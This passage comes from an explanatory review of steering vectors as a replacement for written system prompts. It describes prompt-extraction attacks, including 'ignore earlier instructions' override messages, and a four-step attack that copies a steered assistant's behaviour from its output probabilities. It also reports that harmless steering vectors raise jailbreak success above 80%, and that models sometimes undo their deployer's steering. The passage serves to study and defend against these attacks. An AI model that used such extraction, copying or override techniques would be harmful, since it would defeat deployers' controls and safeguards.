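Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the Gemma-3 tests used revised data and allowed longer answers. The vectors beat prompting on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, and, by a small margin, on Qwen2.5-32B. The Gemma-2-2B result depends on the choice of layer and concepts. For the concepts associated with a later layer, the best vector in the tests by Wu and colleagues scored 0.606, while prompting scored 0.731. Vectors made by simple averaging, the method Alder Kitchen used for its rule about competitors, scored only about 0.3 on both Gemma-2 models.

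Wu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test BiPO, an earlier training objective of the same form as SysVec's. On Gemma-2-9B, BiPO's vectors scored 0.217, while their own scored 0.892. They suspect that BiPO's comparison with the unmodified model keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour, which is a handicap when the target is unusual, such as mentioning a bridge in a programming answer. The same comparison may do less harm in SysVec, which trains towards answers the model already writes when it has the prompt. If so, SysVec's success with ordinary assistant roles is weak evidence that it would work with more unusual instructions.

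LoRA did worse than SysVec, but its results in other comparisons are mixed. When Wu and colleagues trained adapters and vectors with the same objective, LoRA did better on Gemma-2-2B and worse on the three larger models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tuned a LoRA adapter and a second trained add-on, which it calls a shift adapter, separately on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, and the two performed similarly.

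Some 2026 methods catch up with prompting by giving up the fixed vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations at each token of the answer. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

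h' = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v

Training sets the vector w and the number b as well as v. The method adds nothing at a token where h · w + b is negative. For Alder Kitchen's rule, it could steer the model strongly where the answer is about to name a shop and add nothing during a sentence about descaling kettles. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their models compare favourably with prompting on AxBench, but note that their assumptions do not hold for every instruction.

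Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further and replace the vector with a small neural network, FLAS, which moves each activation in several steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · u(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here N is the number of steps, normally three, T sets the strength, and c is a text description of the desired concept. The network u computes a new direction at each step. On concepts that were not in its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.091 for prompting. It needs 97.6 million trained parameters on the smaller model, while a steering vector needs about 2,300. A deployer could change the model's behaviour by rewriting the description, which would remove most of the editing problem, but the tests covered single concepts, not whole system prompts.

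Steering that scores well on AxBench can also seriously damage a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave steered models short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Unsteered, Gemma-2-9B solved 93.0% of the arithmetic problems. It solved 88.6% with a prompt asking for the concept, 68.4% with a vector on only a few tokens of the user's message, and at best 8.6% with a vector on every token. The arithmetic prompts, at around 1,000 tokens, were much longer than AxBench's usual instructions. On these, prompting regained its lead on Qwen2.5-32B, with a steering score of 1.47 against 1.08 for the vector on a few tokens.

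These losses are larger than SysVec's drop of less than 1% on MMLU, probably in part because a vector that forces an unrelated subject into every answer disturbs a calculation more than one that sets a tutor's manner. The type of test may also matter, since a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, while a worked calculation has many tokens in which the vector can cause an error. A deployer whose assistant has to add up orders should test its arithmetic with the vector before replacing the prompt.

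### What one vector may fail to carry

Many production prompts contain much more than a role and a tone. According to tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, Anthropic's full prompt for Claude is over 24,000 tokens long, including tool descriptions. SysVec's five prompts ranged from 261 to 996 tokens.

Exact facts are difficult to convey with a vector. Suppose Alder Kitchen's prompt states that customers can return goods for 45 days and that the repair line closes at 6 p.m. When a customer asks about returns, a model with the prompt in its context window attends to the relevant sentence and copies "45" into the answer. With a vector, the model receives the same added numbers whether the question is about returns or repairs, and its later layers have to produce the right figure from those numbers and the question.

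A vector has enough room to store a long prompt. 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each hold about 65,000 bits, whereas a 996-token prompt takes about 17,000 bits if each token is one of 128,000. But training must also find a vector from which the rest of the model can recover each fact at the right moment. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* does not test whether it does, and its quality score reflects factual errors only when the judge noticed them.

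Tool descriptions leave even less room for error. To look up an order, a model has to write the tool's exact name and put the order number in the expected field, and an answer that is almost right produces an error. None of SysVec's reported tests measures this. Its results do provide some evidence about prompts with many separate instructions, since the five prompts combine several and the answers scored nearly as well as with the text. But SysVec doesn't report how often the model obeyed each instruction. Wu and colleagues did check 20 individual rules with fixed programs, which would catch a single broken rule, but they trained vectors for one rule at a time.

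A rule with an exception requires the control to act differently on similar inputs. Alder Kitchen might allow its assistant to name another company when a customer needs a manufacturer's repair service. A constant push against company names works against that exception, although the model's later layers can weaken the push in some contexts and training can make use of this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues in which a fixed vector that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or the reverse effect on others. SysVec's tests did not include exceptions as a separate category, and an average over 200 questions could hide failures on the few questions where an exception applies.

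A deployer can avoid many of these problems by dividing the prompt. Alder Kitchen could train a vector for the assistant's manner and its silence about competitors, and keep return terms, opening hours and tool descriptions as text. The French test suggests that a vector and a short written instruction can work together, at least for one simple request. Users could still extract all of the text. That would not harm the shop in the case of return terms and opening hours, which it wants customers to know, but an attacker could learn from the tool descriptions what the assistant can do.

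## What can still be recovered when there is no text to extract

An assistant controlled by a vector has no system prompt to repeat, but an attacker can still send it messages and study the replies. The replies might reveal what the instructions were about or help the attacker build a copy that behaves the same way. Cao and colleagues tried both attacks on SysVec in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, and it was much better at hiding what the instructions were about than at preventing the copying.

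### Extraction attacks on a steered model

Cao and colleagues ran ten extraction attacks on each of their three models, first with the system prompt as text and then with only the vector. GPT-4o scored how similar each attack's output was to the real prompt, from 1 to 10. The researchers chose not to count matching characters because a vector does not store the exact sequence of words, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

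The strongest attack on Llama-3-8B told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and quoted a guess at the prompt's opening words so that the model would continue it. This attack scored 8.43 against the text prompt and 3.56 against the vector. PLeak, which uses strings found by computer search, scored even lower against the vector.

| Model | Attack | Similarity, prompt as text | Similarity, SysVec |
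|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain request | 5.12 | 2.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | PLeak | 6.14 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain request | 4.16 | 2.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Ignore" plus guessed opening | 8.43 | 3.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | PLeak | 7.53 | 2.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain request | 5.54 | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | PLeak | 7.19 | 1.40 |

The scores stay above 1 partly because a model that behaves as instructed can still describe its role. If a customer asks Alder Kitchen's steered assistant for its instructions, it may answer that it helps people choose appliances from the shop's range. This answer is close in meaning to part of the real prompt, even though that prompt isn't in the model's context window.

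PLeak's results support this explanation. The attack normally sends several queries and keeps the longest passage the replies share. When the prompt was in the context of Llama-3-8B, this step raised the score from 3.57 to 7.53, because the replies repeated the same text. With the vector, the score barely changed (2.04 without the step and 2.02 with it). Cao and colleagues found that the steered model's replies were similar in meaning but worded differently, so they shared no long passage.

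In another test, the attacker forced the model to begin its reply by announcing its system prompt. Scores against SysVec then ranged from 1.32 to 2.30 on Llama-2 and Mistral, lower than for many of the same attacks without the forced opening. This is probably because the model has no prompt to repeat, so it makes one up after the announcement.

Cao and colleagues give no leakage score for a model with neither a prompt nor a vector, so it is hard to tell how much information a score of about 3 represents. Most of SysVec's score would come from chance resemblance and a generous judge if attacks on such a model also scored 2.5, but from the vector if they scored 1. A second measure, which scores how similar the two texts are in meaning, suggests that little leaks. SysVec scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on it for every attack and model, while one attack on Llama-3-8B reached 0.78 when the prompt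 was supplied as text.

Other ways of taking the prompt's text out of the context protected it about as well as steering with SysVec. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, the average leakage score was 5.68 for the written prompt and 2.94 for SysVec. With the same training time as SysVec, a LoRA adapter scored 2.90 and a soft prompt scored 3.21. The protection therefore comes from removing the text from the context, which can be done without steering.

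### An independent test

Yang and colleagues tested SysVec in 2026 with 50 system prompts and 200 attacks per model. Leakage was even lower than in the original paper, but the answers were much worse. The table uses 1-to-10 scales to compare the vector with a written prompt that includes a warning not to disclose it.

| Model | Leakage, SysVec | Leakage, prompt with warning | Answer quality, SysVec | Answer quality, prompt with warning |
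|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.08 | 4.73 | 3.98 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 | 6.14 | 4.36 | 7.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.95 | 5.76 | 4.13 | 6.64 |

The two results may be connected, because a vector that encodes only part of a prompt can leak less of it. Some of the low leakage may therefore reflect instructions that never reached the model. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor answers to training on a limited set of examples, which cannot cover everything a complex prompt does. They were comparing SysVec with their own defence, AREA, and a vector's quality depends heavily on its training questions and settings. But the gap is large, and SysVec's answers were also worse than AREA's on models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. The near-perfect replacement that Cao and colleagues reported may therefore depend on their choice of prompts and questions.

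Yang and colleagues also used a language model to improve the attacks over many rounds. In one version, the model refined its queries on known prompts and then sent the best ones to the real target. In the other, it had only the target's replies to work from. SysVec leaked less than AREA in the second version. All these attacks were meant to make the target state its instructions, but an attacker who wants to copy the assistant doesn't need the target to state them.

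### Copying the behaviour

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack for an opponent who knows that the target uses SysVec. This attacker has a local copy of the same model, knows which layer the vector acts on, and can see the probabilities the target gives to possible next tokens. The attack has four steps:

1. Send the target 5,000 ordinary questions and record its output scores.
2. Add a substitute vector to the local copy and give it the same questions.
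3. Measure how far the two sets of outputs differ.
4. Adjust the substitute to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The usual form of the measure in the third step, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ_w P(w) · log (P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the probability the target gives to token w and Q(w) is the probability the local copy gives to it. If the target gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the copy gives each 0.5, D is about 0.08. It falls to 0 when the probabilities match.

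Cao and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with the prompt for the *Genshin Impact* character. They scored how well the answers followed the original prompt, with higher scores meaning a better copy. The original vector scored 7.80, the written prompt 7.76 and the substitute vector 6.89. The researchers also used a 2023 method from Morris and colleagues to turn the substitute back into text. Twenty attempts produced prompts that scored 3.35 on average.

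The substitute largely copied the prompt's behaviour, although the wording stayed protected. The paper gives no score for this character without a prompt, but on Llama-3-8B, answers with no prompt averaged 3.49 across all five applications. If the figure were similar here, the substitute would have recovered about four-fifths of the prompt's effect, and the reconstructed text would have been no better than having no prompt. The experiment covered only one prompt on one model, so the proportion could be quite different for others.

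### How realistic the attack is

Cao and colleagues argue that the attack needs unusually strong access, and that sending thousands of queries makes the attacker more likely to be exposed. But some of that access is easier to get if Alder Kitchen steers an openly released model, because a rival can download the same one. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that developers such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish their models' weights while also offering the models as a web service. The attacker still has to work out which model is in use, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have developed methods for this.

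Output probabilities are harder to get from a website's chat window, which shows only text, than from some services for programmers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how to recover probabilities from a service that shows the probability of the most likely token and lets customers raise the score of any other. The attacker finds the smallest increase that makes a chosen token overtake the most likely one, which shows how far behind the chosen token's score was.

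The attacker doesn't need to do this for the whole vocabulary. All the logits come from one final vector of d numbers, so d + 1 probabilities are normally enough to reconstruct the information in that vector. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, Nazir and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about 4,600 values per token instead of 100,277.

An attacker who sees only text might still be able to copy the behaviour. SysVec's training method needs only answers written with the prompt and answers written without it, so a rival could collect the first kind from Alder Kitchen's website, generate the second with the unmodified model, and train a vector on the pairs. Cao and colleagues did not test this, but they concede that training a copy on a model's outputs can in theory get around any defence, provided the target follows its instructions well.

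### Whether the wording could be recovered later

The score of 3.35 for reconstructed text depends as much on the 2023 tool as on SysVec. Cao and colleagues found that the tool could produce only texts much shorter than the prompts they used, and they expect an attacker to need a stronger method.

Nazir and colleagues have since built a tool that recovers hidden prompts using the probabilities for a series of output tokens. The older tool used the probabilities for only one token, but some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later on. The new tool recovered 51% of hidden instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best version of the older one. It recovered 60% of programming requests, which were not part of its training data, but only 13% of everyday conversation. They also report strong results on system prompts, which they consider harder to recover.

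The method for inferring a prompt from output probabilities was tested on models that had the prompt in their context, so it is unclear how well it would work on a steered model. Steering that imitates the prompt's effects well should leave many of the same clues in the probabilities. But no method can recover a sentence that never influenced the outputs, and when several wordings have the same effect, an investigator can only guess which one the deployer used.

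### Why the exact vector is hard to recover

The same kind of ambiguity applies to the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can determine from behaviour alone which one is in use. They start from an approximation for weak steering:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

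Here o is the list of output logits, and J, the Jacobian, is a table showing how much each logit changes when each number in the activation h changes slightly. Suppose a vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. In a toy model with three activation numbers and two logits, let the rows of J be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (2, 0, 0) changes the logits by (2, 0). Adding v₀ = (1, 1, −1) gives (3, 1, −1), which also changes them by (2, 0). Any multiple of v₀ would work as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

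The proof requires that some directions in the activations have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work suggesting that this is often true of large networks, at least approximately. But J changes with the context, so a direction that has no effect on the answer to one question may affect the answer to another. An attacker who asks 5,000 varied questions can therefore rule out many candidate steering vectors. Strong steering may also fall outside the approximation the proof relies on.

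Their experiments provide some support but are inconclusive. They added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The measured trait changed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.131 on Qwen2.5-3B, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. However, a random direction among thousands usually has little to do with any one trait, and two answers can be equally polite but differ in other ways. In another test, with different types of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7, which they attribute to unreliable measurement of traits such as truthfulness.

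Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the measured sentiment differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but the difference would also be small if neither vector had changed the sentiment much.

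The ambiguity matters to an attacker only if they want the deployer's exact numbers. Any equivalent vector works equally well, and the substitute in the SysVec attack worked fairly well without needing to match the original exactly. Someone who breaks into the deployer's server can read the vector from a file. The ambiguity may be a bigger problem for a deployer who suspects theft, because a copied vector can look quite different from the original.

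### Private examples behind the vector

A vector can also reveal something about the examples used to make it. In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital or bank that builds a steering vector from customer records. They developed an attack to detect whether a particular example was in the data, and report that it did so with reasonably high accuracy on ordinary steering vectors. Building a vector from real customer messages may make Alder Kitchen's assistant more useful but also put those customers' privacy at risk.

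Their defence limits how much each example can contribute to the average and then adds random noise. This gives a guarantee called differential privacy:

P(v from D) ≤ e^ε · P(v from D′) + δ

D and D′ are two sets of examples that differ in one entry, and the inequality holds for any set of possible vectors. With ε at 2, one example can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The guarantee weakens with each additional layer the deployer steers. Goel and colleagues found little loss in performance, but they tested vectors made by averaging, not ones trained to replace a whole system prompt.

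### Which secrets are protected

Removing the text protects its exact wording well against the attacks tested so far, but it does little to stop a competitor who only wants an assistant that gives similar answers.

Credentials that never appear in the training answers are protected too, but the model can't use them because the vector doesn't contain them. If the model has to write an access key whenever it calls a mapping service, the vector must be trained to reproduce the key, and a user might then get the model to reveal it. OWASP advises keeping keys out of prompts, which avoids the problem because ordinary code can store the key and make the call. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers about leaks, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract their prompts. The developer of the travel planner cancelled the exposed key, which fixed the problem without changing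 the model.

Rules that the model rarely uses are harder to discover when a vector replaces the written prompt. Suppose Alder Kitchen's assistant offers a 10% discount when a customer threatens to cancel an order. Anyone who extracts a written prompt can read the rule and claim the discount. With a vector, an attacker has to make the threat to discover the rule, and a copy trained on questions about kettles will probably miss it. The shop's own vector may also lack the rule if no training question involved such a threat.

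Users can still recover behaviour that the model shows repeatedly. Customers can work out the shop's rule about competitors from the model's answers, and a rival can collect the same answers to train a copy.

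## Whether users can argue the model out of steered behaviour

A customer who cannot read Alder Kitchen's rule about competitors can still try to talk the assistant out of it. An override attempt is a user message meant to make the model drop a behaviour the deployer has set. It may be a command to ignore earlier instructions, a claim of authority, or a plausible reason for an exception. The few direct tests suggest that override attempts work less well against a steering vector than against a written rule, but those tests covered only small models and simple rules.

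### Why a vector should be harder to argue with

A written rule and a message arguing against it compete for attention in the same context. The rule's share can shrink as the conversation grows, because the attention weights at each step add up to one. If every token received equal attention, a 60-token rule would get 15% of the total in a 400-token conversation and 1.5% in a 4,000-token one. In practice attention is far from equal, but the user can always add text, while the rule stays the same length.

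The software adds the scaled steering vector αv at the chosen layer for each new token, no matter how much the user has written. The vector takes no share of the model's attention.

The user's text does still determine the activation h to which the software adds the vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that the assistant names a rival whenever the number w · h is positive, where w is a fixed direction. With steering, that number becomes

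w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The second term is constant. If it is −4, an ordinary question about cheaper kettles that gives w · h = 2 has a total of −2, and the assistant names no rival. A message that raises w · h to 7 has a total of 3, and the assistant names one. The vector therefore makes persuasion harder but still possible. The deployer can make it harder still by increasing α, but strong steering makes answers less fluent and less relevant.

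Some methods fix the activation's component along a direction instead of shifting it. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, use a formula of this kind to make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format:

h' = h + (z − h · u)u

Here u is a steering vector of length one, and z is the average component along u when the model has a written instruction to use JSON. Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives h' · u = z, so the user's text cannot change that component at that layer. The text can still change every other component, and later layers still attend to the user's message and can rebuild what the formula removed. Experiments are needed to show how far users can exploit this.

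### Twenty rules under attack

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test in May 2025. They took 20 behaviours that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters, answering only in Spanish, or including at least four hashtags. The deployer wanted to prevent each behaviour. In one version, a system prompt placed before or after the user's message forbade it. In the other, the researchers trained a vector towards the behaviour and applied it with a negative coefficient. The user attacked both defences by demanding the behaviour and telling the model to ignore any instruction against it.

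The suppression score works like the AxBench score, except that the first mark is for avoiding the behaviour, so an answer that breaks the rule completely scores 0 however well it reads. The table also includes scores for the same 20 rules when the user asked for the behaviour without telling the model to ignore anything.

| Control | Gemma-3-12B, plain request | Gemma-3-12B, override attempt | Gemma-3-27B, plain request | Gemma-3-27B, override attempt |
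|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule before the user's message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Written rule after the user's message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

On the larger model, the override wording lowered the score of the rule placed before the message by 64%, the rule placed after it by 83%, and the vector by 24%. This is fairly strong evidence that the vector resists this kind of message better, because it lost a smaller share of its score and still scored higher than either rule afterwards. The comparison favours the vector in one respect, because Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using the plain-request results, and the written rules had no comparable adjustment.

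A rule placed after the message did slightly better with plain requests, but its performance fell sharply under attack. The attack's wording may partly explain this, since the example in the paper tells the model to ignore the instructions that follow. Wu and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on larger models, and suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following an instruction to disregard their system prompt. If that holds for today's much larger models, written rules would need other protection.

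The vector's own scores are not high, given a maximum of 2. A score of 0.734 means that many answers broke the rule, missed the question or read badly. The scores also depended heavily on the layer. Under attack, the vector scored 0.952 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31. It worked best against behaviours unusual for the model, such as emojis or a switch of language, and worst against double line breaks, the past tense and the passive voice. Wu and colleagues think that unusual behaviours give training a clearer signal. In one of their examples, the user asks for gift-wrapping instructions written in capital letters, and the steered model announces a guide in all capitals but writes it in ordinary letters.

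Prompting did better in another of their tests, which used subjects instead of formats. The control had to stop the model from discussing 100 concepts when users asked for them. The written rule scored 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B and the vector 1.031, and the result on Gemma-3-12B was similar (1.297 and 1.035). Alder Kitchen's ban on naming rivals is closer to these concepts than to a ban on capital letters. Wu and colleagues did not try override wording on the concepts, so a shop with such a rule can't assume that the vector's advantage on formats carries over.

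The researchers also tried an attack that relies more on examples than on commands. The user's message opens with up to 200 invented questions and answers that all break the rule, then asks a real question. On Gemma-3-12B, the only model in this test, the vector did much better than a rule placed before the message but only about as well as a rule placed after it. This is consistent with the mechanism's limit, since hundreds of examples change the activations far more than a single sentence does. The researchers applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the input and to the answer, so the model processed most of the examples without steering.

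### A forced style, and a long conversation

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tested an override instruction for a different purpose. Companies sometimes train a small model on the answers of a competitor's large one, a practice known as distillation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose that when a provider suspects a customer of this, it should steer the model into a style that makes the answers poor training material, such as dense jargon or long digressions. Their formula scales the push to the size of the activation it meets:

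h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v has length one. A provider could also use a written instruction to ask for the jargon, but a customer who controls the model's instructions could override it.

In one demonstration, Gemma-3-12B received an instruction to disregard any request for technical language and use everyday English. When the jargon came from a written prompt, the model dropped it and explained a sum about babysitting wages in plain words, but when it came from a steering vector, the answer was full of phrases like "the magnitude of pecuniary remittance".

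This is only an illustration, because the paper prints one answer of each kind and gives no success rate. The two answers also seem to be about different problems, since the steered one concerns saving up for a wallet. The steered answer was no longer useful by the time it proposed applying calculus. However, the override was in the system prompt, and models usually give instructions there more weight than those in a user's message, so it was harder to resist than an instruction from an ordinary user.

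In their main experiments, Ngo and Chattopadhyay stopped adding the jargon vector after 150 tokens of the answer. Without such a limit, the digression style produced rambling that never reached an answer. A deployer who wants to steer the model throughout its answer may therefore have to steer it less strongly.

Resistance can also mean that a behaviour lasts through a long conversation in which nobody argues. Cao and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B by inserting up to ten questions and answers before a test question, then having GPT-4o score the reply as in their other tests. When the prompt was given as text, the scores fell towards 1, the lowest mark, as the history grew, but with the system vector they stayed about the same at every length.

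The earlier questions were ordinary, so the experiment measures forgetting and provides little evidence about persuasion. It may also exaggerate the forgetting. Llama-2 has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, and at the longest histories the model with the text prompt repeated irrelevant material at random, which looks more like reaching the limit of its capacity than forgetting an instruction. Current models have windows hundreds of times larger, and the test would have to be repeated on them before a deployer could count on this advantage.

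### Models that recover while the vector is still acting

Adding a steering vector at every token doesn't guarantee that its effect will stay constant. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model can detect that its answer has gone wrong and start again, even while the software is still adding the vector.

Researchers asked five models to explain how to do things such as organise a closet or calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, most of which have a recognisable meaning. For each direction, the researchers set the strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions. It began explaining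 probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started over. The new attempt scored 75, although it still contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate (3.6%), so the result does not depend on the autoencoder.

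When the request included one added sentence telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, the model restarted in 31.7% of its answers and recovered in 14.8%. The added sentence nearly quadrupled the share of answers in which the model partly undid the steering. A user could write such a sentence without knowing anything about the vector.

McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, and it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, nearly always successfully. The steered model, given a similar beginning, tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of them. The restart therefore seems to depend mostly on the model reading its own text, and the vector seems to interfere with it. How the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Recent on-topic text accounted for roughly half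 of the improvement, and the rest must come from something else in the model's computation. Setting 26 related features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%.

The model recovered mainly at medium steering strengths, because weak steering left nothing to correct and very strong steering produced repetitive text that the model could not recover from. The method counts only corrections the model states explicitly, so the true rate of recovery could be higher.

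The model is less likely to correct for Alder Kitchen's vector in this way. An answer about kettles that leaves out rival shops is still on topic, so it contains nothing odd to prompt a correction. The finding matters more for a deployer who steers the model away from what the user plainly asked for. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish an attacker's vector from its own deployer's, so the same tendency could both protect it from tampering and interfere with legitimate control.

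### A firmer rule can weaken other safeguards

Deployers care about some behaviours they never steer, especially the refusals that developers train into a model. A jailbreak is a message that gets past those refusals. Xiong and colleagues examined whether a vector meant for a harmless purpose makes jailbreaks easier. The attackers in their tests could only send messages and read replies.

One steering vector made Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B less likely to refuse harmless requests. It was built from 100 ordinary instructions paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. A second vector, built from requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, steered them towards JSON output. The first vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3, which had little room to improve. The second raised the share of valid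 JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The steered models were also easier to jailbreak. When programs reworded each of 400 harmful requests in response to the model's replies, the attack success rate rose above 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%. Some of the increase appeared without any rewording.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training depends heavily on the model opening with a refusal, and both vectors make other openings more likely. Once the model has started to answer, it tends to continue. This is unsurprising for the compliance vector, which is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying because the format has nothing to do with safety. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports the same problem for vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning, though it words the general claim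 more cautiously, as something steering can do.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may start with stronger refusals. But a deployer can't assume that steering makes a model more resistant to users in every respect. A vector may keep the assistant to its format while making it more likely to answer a dangerous question. Alder Kitchen would need to repeat its safety tests with each vector switched on.

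### Users with a good reason

All these tests count it as a failure when the model does what the user wants, which is right if the user is an attacker. But Wu and colleagues suppressed answering in Spanish, among other behaviours, and changes of language were among those their vector blocked best. Their test would not distinguish a customer who reads only Spanish from an attacker, and a more effective vector would make that customer less likely to get an answer they can read.

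Suppose a customer tells Alder Kitchen's assistant that her kettle is smoking, the shop's repair line is closed, and she needs the name of someone nearby who can look at it. If the rule against naming rivals is in the context window, the model can read it together with her explanation. It might recognise that the rule was about sales and make an exception, or tell her that it may not name other companies so that she knows to look elsewhere. If the deployer uses a steering vector instead, no text states the rule or its purpose. Her explanation may shift the activations enough to get her a name, but only in the way a clever manipulation would, and the deployer has chosen the steering strength to make such shifts difficult.

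It can be reasonable to have rules that nobody can argue with. A shop assistant should never give out another customer's address, however moving the story, because people who want the address will come with persuasive stories. Many organisations don't let front-line staff make exceptions to such a rule, but allow a manager to grant them. A deployer could do the same with a vector if users could appeal to a person. Otherwise, the deployer has to foresee every justified exception before training, because users cannot raise one afterwards.

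A written exception alongside the vector might help with foreseeable cases. SysVec's French test suggests that a steered model still follows some text, but the instruction in that test did not contradict anything the vector encoded. An exception does contradict the vector, and if the deployer's text can override it, similar text from a user may too.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering tries to avoid this by adding the vector only to some inputs. In a simple form,

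h' = h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is 1 if the activation meets a condition and 0 if it does not. The condition can be that h · c exceeds a threshold, where c is a direction that separates two kinds of request. Alder Kitchen could compute c from questions about prices and questions about repairs, and steer only on the first kind. The customer with the smoking kettle would then get her answer. The approach might also limit the damage that Xiong and colleagues found, since they applied their compliance vector to every request, harmful ones included.

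Wu and colleagues tried several ways of varying when and how strongly their vectors steered the model, including a learned strength for each token and a detector that switched steering on when the concept was weak. Quality barely improved. They did not test exceptions, though, and a condition that adds nothing to average quality could still matter to the customers who qualify for an exception.

If the steering condition responds to reasons, users can try to argue their way past it, because their text shapes the activation that g takes as input. Anyone who learns that repair questions switch the steering off can mention a broken kettle and then ask for the cheapest shop in town. If the shop deploying the model tightens the condition, it will block more of these users but also turn away more customers with real repairs. It can both resist false claims and treat honest customers fairly only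 to the extent that the condition distinguishes true reasons from false ones, and the model usually has no way to check whether a reason is true.

Research on safety steering shows that a learned condition can transfer poorly to messages it was not trained on. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer, a method that learns to push activations towards refusal during a jailbreak and leave harmless requests alone. They trained it for Mistral-7B on one, two, three and all six families of attack, and scored the harmfulness of the replies as a percentage. When AlphaSteer was trained on one family, replies to that family scored 8.78%, but replies to the other five averaged 32.29%. With three families in the training data, the average for the other three was still 29.58%. Adding a family to the training data usually solved the problem for that family, and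 in one case the score fell from 35.78% to 1.89%.

Chen and colleagues give no score for the unsteered model in this comparison, so it is unclear how much protection remained against the unfamiliar attacks. Still, the large gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar attacks suggests that the steering was fitted to features of particular attacks rather than to what they have in common.

Their own method trains on simulated attacks. It takes the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, searches for directions that turn the refusal into an answer, and uses the results as training material. A small neural network f then assigns a value to each activation, with higher values for refusals, and the software moves the activation uphill in several steps:

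h_(k+1) = h_k + η∇f(h_k)

The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which f rises fastest, and η is the step size. Training makes the gradient almost zero for harmless requests and large for simulated jailbreaks, so the same function determines both whether the model is steered and how. Chen and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in most tests across three models and the six attack families. Those families were already well known, so the study can't show how well the method would work against an attacker who designs a new message to get past this defence.

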